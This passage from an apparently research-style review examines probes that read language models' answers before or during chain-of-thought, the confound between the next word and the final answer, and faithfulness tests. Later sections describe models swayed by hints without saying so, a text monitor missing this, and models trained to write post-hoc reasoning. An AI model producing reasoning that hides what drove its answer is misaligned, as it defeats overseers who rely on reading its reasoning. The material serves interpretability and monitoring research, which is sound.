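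Suppose also that seven of eight free continuations from step 1 end in yes. Wang and Zhu's rule would then place the moment at step 1. Dalton requires the answer to be correct at that step and every later one, which gives step 4, because the answer changes back to no at step 3. Scalena and colleagues place their boundary at the largest jump in confidence, which is at step 5. If we treat these probabilities as the model's preference, Zhang and colleagues' threshold is first met at step 7.

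Suppose the right answer was no but the model still ended with yes. Dalton's rule would find no commitment anywhere, and neither would Wang and Zhu's at step 1, where only one continuation in eight would be correct. Both rules treat a model committed to a wrong answer as uncommitted. The largest jump and the preference threshold would stay where they were, although Scalena and colleagues would have excluded the trace from their analysis.

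Rules that track the model's own answer are better suited to studying commitment. They still establish only that the answer stops changing, not that the state behind it causes the output.

### A decision that appears at the end

In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), probes could read a model's decision only once its reasoning was over. Qwen3-8B was given part of a conversation between several people and had to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, probes on the model's states predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier that used only the text of the conversation reached 0.631, so the states added little or nothing. At the end of the reasoning, the probes' AUC was 0.976. A plot of every layer shows the same pattern, so the choice of layer does not explain the early failure.

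Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide immediately, without reasoning. In that version, probes at the end of the prompt reached 0.997. The probes can therefore detect a decision that early, so their limits don't explain the original model's late decision. The result also shows that a model of this size can decide within the prompt if it is trained to.

The probe's high score at the end is less informative than its low score at the start. By the end, the model has usually written out its conclusion, and the researchers warn that a probe may recover it from that text. It may also pick up the words the model is about to write. The experiment shows that the decision was not readable at the start, but it does not show exactly when the decision formed.

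It also exposes a weakness in forced answering. Without reasoning, the original model chose to speak at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short moved its decisions back towards speaking. When Mendi and Bent replaced the missing part with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed, so much of the effect came from disturbing the format. The first half of the real reasoning moved decisions modestly back towards the original ones. A forced answer that differs from the final one may therefore reflect the model's default response to an interruption, and the model may have been closer to its final decision than the forced answer suggests.

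### Stopping early

Once its answer has stopped changing, a model could save time by giving it immediately. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning when the probe's confidence reached a threshold and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97%.

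Scalena and colleagues' probes gave a similar trade-off. When they stopped GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500 at the first signal of a final answer, it used 39% fewer tokens and kept 89% of its accuracy. Waiting for five such signals in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On the logic puzzles, their usual setting saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy dropped from 97% to 86%.

Wang and Zhu stopped the main reasoning trace when enough free continuations agreed. This shortened the trace by 70% to 78% and raised accuracy by one to five points, but the extra continuations increased total tokens three to five times. The method therefore saves time only if the continuations run in parallel.

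Stopping early can raise accuracy because models sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. With a looser threshold, early stopping gave the right answer to 29 problems that Qwen3-8B got wrong after its full reasoning. Wang and Zhu found that in those traces the model had first reached the right answer and then replaced it. The right answer was recoverable early, and even written in the trace, although the model had not committed to it.

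## Whether a probe reads the decision or the next word

A model often names several possible answers while reasoning before it settles on one. Just before it writes a name, its internal state must contain what it needs to produce that name. A probe that predicts the final answer from this state may therefore be detecting the coming word, which is often the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, designed an experiment to distinguish detecting the coming word from detecting the final answer. In two models, their probes predicted the coming word far better than the final answer. With a different model, task and type of probe, the result was the opposite.

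The problem is most serious in the middle of a reasoning trace, where Boppana and colleagues used probes. Cox and colleagues placed theirs at the end of the prompt, where the next word is the start of the reasoning and usually not an answer.

### One position with two labels

Han and colleagues wrote puzzles in which a model has to pick one of about five candidates. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features of the text don't reveal the answer. Their main model, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote its reasoning as ordinary text with its thinking mode off and solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles.

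Suppose the candidates are Anna, Ben, Carla, David and Eva. The model writes "The second rule excludes Ben, which leaves Carla" and answers Carla. At the word "excludes", the next candidate mentioned is Ben, but the final answer is Carla. The researchers trained two probes of the same kind on the state at such tokens, one to predict the next candidate mentioned and the other to predict the final answer. If the state contains information only about the next word, the final-answer probe should fail.

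The candidates differ between puzzles, so the probes can't use fixed classes such as yes and no. Instead, they give each candidate k a score

s(k) = (U h)·(V a(k))

where h is the state and a(k) is the model's own vector for the candidate. The trained matrices U and V reduce each vector to four numbers, which limits how much a probe can memorise.

The main analysis uses one token per puzzle, the one just before the model first mentions a wrong candidate. It excludes puzzles the model got wrong and puzzles where it named the right candidate first, which leaves 353 puzzles for Qwen3.5-4B. The second excluded group may be the puzzles where the model decided earliest.

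### The emission gap

The two labels have different chance levels. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would score 1/(K − 1). Averaged over the puzzles for Qwen3.5-4B, these levels are 0.186 and 0.234. Han and colleagues subtract each from the matching accuracy and call the difference the emission gap:

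gap = (next-mention accuracy − its chance level) − (final-answer accuracy − its chance level)

The probes for Qwen3.5-4B predicted the next mention with an accuracy of 0.966 and the final answer with an accuracy of 0.221. This gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.697

which matches the reported 0.696 apart from rounding. In Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies were 0.867 and 0.240, and the gap was 0.575. Shuffling the labels or moving the probes to a random position in the reasoning brought next-mention accuracy down to about chance or below.

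On a public set of logic puzzles, the gap for Qwen3.5-4B was 0.511. Only 61 of these puzzles had a suitable position before the model named the right answer, so this figure includes positions after that point.

Both final-answer accuracies are slightly above chance, but the probes could achieve this even if no weak decision is present. The next mention is never the final answer at these positions, so a probe that detects "Ben" can rule Ben out and guess among the others. This would give an accuracy of 1/(K − 1), or 0.234 for Qwen and 0.244 for Llama, and the measured accuracies are just below those values. The final-answer probes may therefore detect only that the final answer isn't the next word. With this stricter chance level for the final answer, Qwen's gap would be about 0.745.

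The same explanation may apply to a larger set of 883 puzzles, which includes positions after the right answer has appeared. The final-answer probe scored 0.232 on this set, which was high enough for Han and colleagues to classify both labels as readable but slightly below 1/(K − 1), which is 0.236 for this set.

### Close to the answer and across layers

The final answer became readable in Qwen3.5-4B shortly before the model wrote it. Accuracy was 0.182, about chance, sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before the mention and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after.

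The rise fits either a coming word or a decision made in those last few tokens. The fall fits a coming word better, since we would not expect a decision to fade as soon as the model has stated it. This isn't conclusive, because the model can attend to the written answer and no longer needs to keep it in the current state. Xu and colleagues also found a late jump close to the written answer in the Parity task, but in that task the model cannot determine the answer until it has counted the last digit.

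These results come from layer 32, the last in Qwen3.5-4B, where a state has to predict the next token. To check whether this explains the gap, the researchers trained new probes at lower layers, using the same positions before wrong candidates:

| Layer | Next-mention accuracy | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.204 | 0.173 |
| 20 | 0.906 | 0.212 |
| 24 | 0.946 | 0.196 |
| 28 | 0.966 | 0.204 |
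| 32 | 0.966 | 0.221 |

Probes can read the next word well before the last layer, but their accuracy on the final answer stays near chance at every layer tested. Probing a middle layer is therefore not enough to avoid the confound. Han and colleagues tested each probe only at its own layer, so the table gives five diagonal entries of each label's cross-depth matrix. They did not repeat the sweep in Llama.

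### Planted signals

A probe might score near chance because it is too insensitive to detect the answer. To test this, the researchers added the right candidate's vector to every state before a wrong mention, then retrained the final-answer probe. Its accuracy in Qwen3.5-4B was 0.975 with the vector at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth of that strength, 0.249 at about a thirtieth, and 0.221 with nothing added.

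The probe can therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this kind. Its next-mention accuracy of 0.966 is close to its score for a full-strength planted answer, while its score for the real final answer is below that for the weakest planted one. The test was less successful on the public logic puzzles, where accuracy stayed at chance with a signal at a tenth of full strength.

A planted signal shows only that the probe can find an answer in the format the researchers chose. The model may represent its choice along other directions, or in a way this kind of probe cannot detect. Larger probes did not help on states from before the reasoning, the only place Han and colleagues tried them. As the probes grew to 6.3 million weights, accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.300 to 0.959, but accuracy on new puzzles never exceeded 0.193, where chance was 0.176.

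### When the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, using four-option questions from the general knowledge test MMLU. They fixed the rules for this experiment before generating the data. They used attention probes like those of Boppana and colleagues, which can draw on all the text so far. The final answer was the letter the model eventually gave, right or wrong, and the next mention was the first option letter in the following 64 tokens. They scored every position in the reasoning where these two letters differed, on 467 questions not used for training.

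Probes could read both the next mention and the final answer, but the final answer was much easier to read. At layer 22, the next-mention probe beat a fixed guess of the most common letter by 0.230, and the final-answer probe beat it by 0.628. At layer 31, the margins were 0.173 and 0.576.

Several checks suggest that this probe detects something about the model's own choice. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%. At positions before any option letter had appeared in the reasoning, it beat the fixed guess by 0.402. Copying the most recently mentioned letter would have beaten the fixed guess by only 0.175 overall. An upcoming mention of a letter therefore can't explain every early reading of a final answer.

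However, the comparison between the two labels is uneven. The final answer stays the same throughout a trace, while the next mention keeps changing. Guessing one letter per question can therefore predict the final answer perfectly, but it can match the next mention at no more than 57.7% of positions. The next mention may also be dozens of tokens away, whereas in the puzzle experiment it was the very next word. There is no obvious reason for the current state to contain a word that far ahead. As with R1, the attention probe may also be reading the final answer from an earlier token instead of the current one.

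### The attempt to explain the reversal

The two experiments differ in their models, tasks, positions, probes and labels, and in whether the thinking mode was on. To separate the model from the task, the researchers crossed two models with two tasks and used the Qwen3-8B procedure for all four combinations. Only half of the comparison produced results:

| Model | Puzzles | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | No result, because most next-mention probes failed to train | Final answer easier to read, but exploratory |
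| Qwen3-8B | No result, because a next-mention probe failed to train at each layer | Final answer easier to read |

For Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, the final-answer margin was larger by 0.356 at layer 19. Han and colleagues call this result exploratory because some probes failed a training check, and they wrote a new procedure before continuing. At layer 27, one of the three final-answer probes was invalid, so the average there is unreliable.

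Both orders have now appeared in the same model, which suggests that the order can reverse without a change of model. The task, the thinking mode, the positions and the type of probe remain possible causes, alone or in combination. The study has no results for the puzzles under the new procedure, so its data cannot distinguish between these causes.

The states may have contained the upcoming word even though the probes failed. On the same kind of puzzle, the simpler probe had read such a word from Qwen3.5-4B's states with 0.966 accuracy, although those states came immediately before the word and thinking mode was off.

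The order in which a model discusses options can mislead a probe. In another attempt, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a probe predicted the next option with an accuracy of 0.794 and the final answer with an accuracy of 0.303. But a next-option probe trained on shuffled labels still scored 0.426, well above the one third expected by chance. Models tend to go through the options from A to D, so some letters are more likely to come next regardless of what the state contains. The researchers required this control to score near chance, so they did not count the result as support.

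### Changing the coming word

Han and colleagues tried two interventions in Qwen3.5-4B to see what the signals do. In the first, they steered the state at layer 20 in the direction that raised the probe's score for a chosen candidate. As a check, they applied this steering at the point where the model was about to write its answer, and none of 400 answers changed. Because the steering failed even there, it couldn't show whether an earlier state matters, so they drew no conclusion from it.

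They then swapped whole states within the same reasoning trace. In the earlier example, this would mean replacing the state just before "Ben" with the one from just before "David". The next mention switched to the new candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no swap.

The large effect on the next mention is not surprising, because a state just before a name has to help produce that name. The small effect on the final answer fits the idea that the next word is separate from the choice. But the model could still use the puzzle and the earlier reasoning, so it could mention David and still reach Carla. The researchers also did not check whether replacing a single state at this layer could ever change the final answer. The experiment was exploratory, and they do not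 claim that the answer is independent of the state they replaced.

### Both labels in the same cross-depth matrix

A probe that works across many layers could still be reading the next word. The tuned-lens translators of Belrose and colleagues predict the next token, and they usually transferred to nearby layers with little loss. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained similar lenses on eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and compared the directions that neighbouring layers' lenses correct most strongly. The similarity rose in the lower layers, stayed fairly level through a middle phase that covered 59% of the depth on average, and fell near the top. Small differences in direction between neighbouring layers can add up, but we would still expect a probe that reads the next word to produce roughly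 a broad square in the middle of a cross-depth matrix.

What a probe reads can also change with depth. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained a small 12-layer transformer to complete patterns. It should complete "sun moon" with "sun" after "cat dog cat", and with "moon" after "cat dog dog". They trained probes at the last token of the prompt to predict whether a given word was the right completion, using one pattern for training, then tested the probes on the other pattern.

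Within one pattern, the correct completion is always in the same position in the word pair, so a probe can succeed by detecting either the position or the answer. In the other pattern, these two cues give opposite predictions. There, probes from layers 0 to 4 always followed position and so got every answer wrong, while probes from layers 7 to 11 always followed the answer.

Li and Webb conclude that the early layers represent an abstract role and the later ones the answer. But the probes read the state at the pair's second word, so the early probes could find the order by detecting which word is at that position. The right answer is also the next word, so the later probes may be detecting that. In a matrix built from one pattern, a probe trained on layer 2 could fail on layer 9 because the content had changed, and the failure could be mistaken for a change in the answer's format.

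A researcher can distinguish a decision from an upcoming word by building two cross-depth matrices, one for the final answer and one for the next mention, from the same positions and held-out questions. If the next-mention matrix has a square of above-chance accuracy and the final-answer matrix stays at chance, the stable code represents the upcoming word.

For yes-or-no questions, the researcher also needs to choose positions so that, for each final answer, the next mention matches it half the time. The next mention alone then gives an AUC of 0.5. If the two matched at 80% of positions, a probe that perfectly detects the next mention and nothing else would have an AUC of 0.80 for the final answer at every layer where it works. Using only positions where the two differ, as Han and colleagues did, would make the problem worse. With two candidates, the final answer is then always the opposite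 of the next mention, so a probe could reach an AUC of 1 by detecting the next mention and reversing it.

Leaving out tokens that already contain the answer also helps. Dalton did this for addition problems, omitting probes for a result digit at the tokens where the model writes the result.

The pre-CoT position needs a different control, because the next word there is rarely a possible answer. The opening words may still indicate the answer, for example if the model begins differently when a sentence is implausible. A researcher could compare questions the model answers "yes" with questions it answers "no", using only cases where the reasoning starts with the same few words. In Chen and colleagues' program study, the answer is itself the next token, so the design cannot separate the decision from the next token. To separate them, the prompt would have to make the model write something else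 before the answer.

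## What early and stable answers say about faithful reasoning

Suppose a probe reads a model's eventual answer at the pre-CoT position, and the same probe works across many layers. It is tempting to conclude that the model had already decided and that its reasoning is post-hoc. This conclusion combines several claims, and each needs its own kind of test:

| Claim | Test that supports it |
|---|---|
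| The answer is readable before the reasoning | Probes at the pre-CoT position, with a control for the next word |
| The answer keeps the same code | A cross-depth matrix |
| The state that holds the answer drives the output | Steering, or replacing the state with one from another question |
| The reasoning does not change the answer | Removing the reasoning, cutting it short or corrupting it |

The off-diagonal entries of a cross-depth matrix bear only on the claim that the code is stable. If the other three claims hold, the reasoning is post-hoc whether or not the code is stable. To call the reasoning unfaithful as well, a researcher has to show that the text misstates or omits what determined the answer.

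### A stable code is not a fixed answer

A model's answer can stay the same while the way its layers represent that answer changes. On the Mbappe question, a middle layer might represent the sentence as plausible, a higher one might turn this into "yes", and the last few might turn "yes" into the letter of an option. A probe trained on the middle layer would fail near the top, even though the answer had not changed. Similarly, the brain pattern for a typist's next letter keeps changing while the letter stays the same.

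A probe can also find a stable early leaning that the reasoning later overturns. Suppose the state at the colon encodes a leaning towards yes or no along the same direction in every layer from 10 to the top, and the reasoning reverses that leaning on one question in five. A probe that decodes the leaning perfectly would then produce a flat square with an AUC of about 0.80 for the final answer.

Models do drop answers they have held with some confidence, as R1 did on the question about `print tuple[0]`. Scalena and colleagues found many such cases when they forced GPT-OSS 20B to answer partway through its reasoning on MATH-500. The model gave the answers it later replaced an average probability of 0.69. Traces with a replaced answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer.

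A cross-depth matrix also covers only one token. The model runs hundreds more forward passes after the colon, so a square in the matrix at the colon doesn't show whether the code lasts through the reasoning.

### Hints that push a model towards an answer

One way to study a predetermined answer is to supply it in a hint. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested Qwen3-8B (in thinking mode), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint for one of the options. Some hints said that an expert favoured the option, others presented it as the model's own earlier reply, and others marked it as correct in a metadata tag. The questions came from four sets covering general knowledge, algebra, school science and common sense. For three of the sets, the researchers used 3,200 questions for training and 800 for testing, and for the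 science set they used 800 and 200.

They call a response *motivated* if the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option, *resistant* if the model kept its original answer, and *aligned* if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Models rarely switched to a third option, so the hint seems to have caused most of the changes. The supposed earlier reply changed answers most often, and the metadata tag least often.

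To find cases where the text doesn't reveal the hint's influence, the researchers left out responses to the expert and metadata hints if the reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then trained nonlinear probes to detect motivated responses. Before the reasoning began, the probes distinguished these from all other responses with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82.

The probes were also compared with a monitor, GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Both had to distinguish motivated responses from aligned ones, since resistant responses can be identified from the answer alone. Last-layer probes applied before the model wrote anything did about as well as the monitor. Those applied after the reasoning did much better than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma and slightly better for Llama. On one science question, Qwen switched from A to B because of a metadata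 tag. The monitor missed this, while the probe gave the response a score of 0.954.

The monitor, GPT-5-nano, was at a disadvantage, though. It is a small model and had only written instructions, whereas the probes were trained on many labelled examples with the same kind of hint. Removing responses that mentioned the hint also removed the easiest cases for a reader. The results show that the model's states contain information this monitor did not find in the text, but a better reader might have found some of it.

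The early probes may not be detecting a decision either. To distinguish motivated from aligned responses, a probe only needs to detect whether the hinted option matches the one the model would have chosen without the hint. The state could contain both options before the model has settled on either, and a nonlinear probe could compare them. Nonlinear probes had their clearest advantage over linear ones before the reasoning, which fits this explanation. Mirtaheri and Belkin present early commitment as a hypothesis. They did not intervene on the states, and they tested each probe only at its own layer, so the study supports at most the claim about readability.

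They also trained probes to identify which option the hint named. For Qwen on general knowledge questions with an expert hint, accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The probes could usually identify the hinted option at the end even when the model had rejected it, so they were not simply detecting the final answer.

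The model can attend to the hint in the prompt at any time, so it doesn't need to carry the hint through every token. But the dip shows that a matrix from the start of the reasoning can reveal little about the middle. Even if every layer at the colon represented the hinted option in the same way, a probe a few hundred tokens later might not detect it.

### Comparing the answer's timing with the text

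Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when an answer becomes readable with the logit lens and when it appears in the text. They studied nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks of mathematics, logic, planning, knowledge and science. After each reasoning step, they used the lens to measure the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far.

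Their main measure is the share of steps at which these two yes-or-no readings agree. If the probability passes 0.3 at step 3 of a ten-step trace and the text reaches the answer at step 7, the readings disagree at steps 3 to 6 and the agreement is 60%. Agreement averaged 61.9% over all models and benchmarks, ranging from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on a knowledge test.

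The researchers cross-checked the logit lens in several ways. The tuned lens matched its results at least 99.2% of the time in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark they tried. Patchscopes, which inserts a state into a different prompt to find out what the state contains, agreed with the logit lens on about three quarters of steps. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes detected the answer, so the logit lens seems more likely to miss an answer than to detect one that isn't there.

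They also tested whether the answer's direction affects the output, by replacing the state h with

h − α(h·d)d

where d is a vector of length 1 that points towards the answer token. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, or 11 of 20. However, the formula removes the direction only when α is 1. The researchers also tried strengths of 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. At 10, the component along d becomes −9 times its original size. The output sometimes collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word at high strengths, so some of the changes may reflect general damage. Pushing equally hard along a random direction would show how many.

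Li and colleagues classify 58.0% of 168,302 mismatch events as "confabulated steps", which they describe as text written after the model has settled on its answer. But a step meets their criterion whenever the two readings disagree and the probability changes by less than 0.02. A step can also meet it when the text already contains the answer and the logit lens does not detect it. The lens can miss the answer because it predicts the next token, which at the end of a step is usually not the answer. In one trace, Qwen2.5-14B derived a minimum value of 16 while the lens gave that answer a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 only at the next step, when the model stated its conclusion.

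About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces in which the lens did not detect the answer at least two steps before the text reached it. These traces should have few steps between commitment and the stated answer, unless the text never states the correct answer, so many of the counted steps may not follow a commitment. In a closer check of 1,704 confabulated steps, the probability stayed above 0.3 throughout, but those steps make up less than 2% of the total.

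Interventions on the text give better evidence that some steps do nothing. Replacing a confabulated step with text from another question's trace lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for a neighbouring step. Cutting the reasoning at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. The gain over cutting at a neighbouring step was about 8 points on two sets of logic puzzles, but there was no gain on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond. On another logic benchmark, replacing confabulated steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so their text clearly affected the answers there.

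### How important a step looks and how important it is

The wording of a reasoning step may not show whether the step is idle or useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two self-checks in one geometry solution. The first mentions a possible error in the problem setup, and the second suggests that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first check had no effect on the chance that the model would reach its final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

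They measure a step's importance by its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The researchers measured how much each step changed the chance of reaching the trace's original final answer. They sampled 50 continuations from the text before the step and 50 from the text with the step added, then compared the shares that reached that answer. They called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In their main test set, from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential.

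Other language models then tried to find these steps from the text. Random guessing scores about 0.02, and even perfect knowledge of the true importance values would score only about 0.5 to 0.6, because the measured values are estimates. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of that maximum. Models trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong final answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct solutions. The wrong solutions may be easier because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer.

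This is equally a problem for anyone who judges reasoning to be performative because it looks like filler and for a monitor that relies on a convincing self-check.

The same measure gives some of the clearest evidence that a cue can nearly determine an answer in advance. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 real-life stories and asked whether the author was in the wrong. A cue that the author was not in the wrong reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, and raised how often the model gave that answer from 37% to 95%.

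A low advantage still doesn't show that the reasoning was unnecessary, because advantage measures how much a step changes what we can predict about the answer. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. The chance of a correct answer is 100% before and after each step, so every step has an advantage of zero. But if the model wrote a different value for one part of the expression, its final answer might be wrong.

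### Reasoning as a check

A model may also use its reasoning to check an answer it already has. For example, it might start with a 70% preference for an answer, test it and end at 99%. The answer stayed the same, but it would have changed if the test had failed. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, make a similar point about models that consider alternatives and then return to their first answer. In their experiments on common-sense, analytical and science questions, reasoning changed the answer in 65% of cases for models distilled from R1, but in only about a quarter for instruction-tuned models and models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. In QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, confidence often shifted during the reasoning even when the answer stayed the same.

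Li and colleagues argue that genuine checking would sometimes lead to a revised answer, and they found no revisions during confabulated steps in 314 traces. But their definition of a confabulated step makes this result almost certain, because a step that revised the answer would normally change the answer's probability by more than 0.02 and so would not count as confabulated.

Reasoning seems to matter more on harder questions. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in one step of a correct solution by Gemma 2 9B, deleted the steps after it and let the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on a general knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The planted errors were wrong numbers or operations in the mathematics problems and false statements in the other two sets. To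 separate the effect of difficulty from that of error type, they also planted numerical errors in harder arithmetic problems from the reasoning set, and the model reached a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases.

Answers to harder questions are probably less stable, so some of these failures might have happened without the planted error. But the continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the planted words, which suggests that the error had an effect.

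The low rate on easy problems is harder to interpret. Jia and Mu describe reasoning as decorative when the model ignores the error, but the model could recalculate the right value from the question and the earlier steps, which are still in the text. Cox and colleagues note that such tests count a model's reasoning as unfaithful when the model gives the right answer despite a false argument, although this is arguably what we want it to do.

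Dalton tested whether written reasoning is useful by giving one model's reasoning on addition problems to another. Three versions of Olmo 3, from successive stages of training, were all more accurate when given reasoning from the final version. The reasoning was therefore useful, though the final version might still have computed the answer before writing it.

### Faithful reasons for an answer that came first

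Whether an early answer makes reasoning unfaithful depends partly on the definition of faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the prompt to influence the answer through the written reasoning. Under this definition, the reasoning is unfaithful if the model takes its answer directly from the prompt, even if the written reasoning is accurate.

If faithful reasoning only has to reflect the process that produced the answer, it matters less whether the answer comes first. By the end of the Mbappe prompt, a model might have matched Mbappe's sport to the phrase and concluded that the sentence is plausible. If it then writes down that match, its reasoning comes after the answer but still gives the real grounds for it. A researcher could test this by changing the model's internal representation of Mbappe's sport before the reasoning begins. The answer should change if the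 stated grounds are the real ones.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found evidence that when a model settles on an answer can be a misleading guide to whether its reasoning is faithful. They put cues in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and tracked the model's confidence in the suggested answer. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, confidence rose during reasoning that never acknowledged the cue. The text helped to produce the answer but left out an important reason for it, and a test based on when the answer formed would have classified this misleading reasoning as genuine. In QwQ-32B, confidence was high from the start even when the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence, so the same test would have classified faithful reasoning as post-hoc.

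Post-hoc reasoning can occur without a hint. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases in which the model has already committed to an answer and does not use its subsequent reasoning, though that reasoning is often sound and takes account of the premises. Even if each sentence is true, the text is misleading because its argument had no effect on the answer.

A link between a model's internal states and its explanation doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) trained models to align their explanations with the results of a program that checks them. In a test on computer code, the internal representations matched 98.6% of the time, but the models wrote fluent descriptions of unrelated algorithms.

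Researchers could use a known case of post-hoc reasoning to check which tests detect it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) created one by putting the correct answer in the prompt and training a model to write plausible reasoning for it. The training examples reused reasoning originally written without the answer, so the wording alone should reveal little about whether the reasoning is post-hoc. Researchers could compare this model's cross-depth matrix with that of a model trained on the same reasoning without the answer in the prompt. They would need to account for the possibility that a probe succeeds on the first model by reading the answer copied from its prompt.
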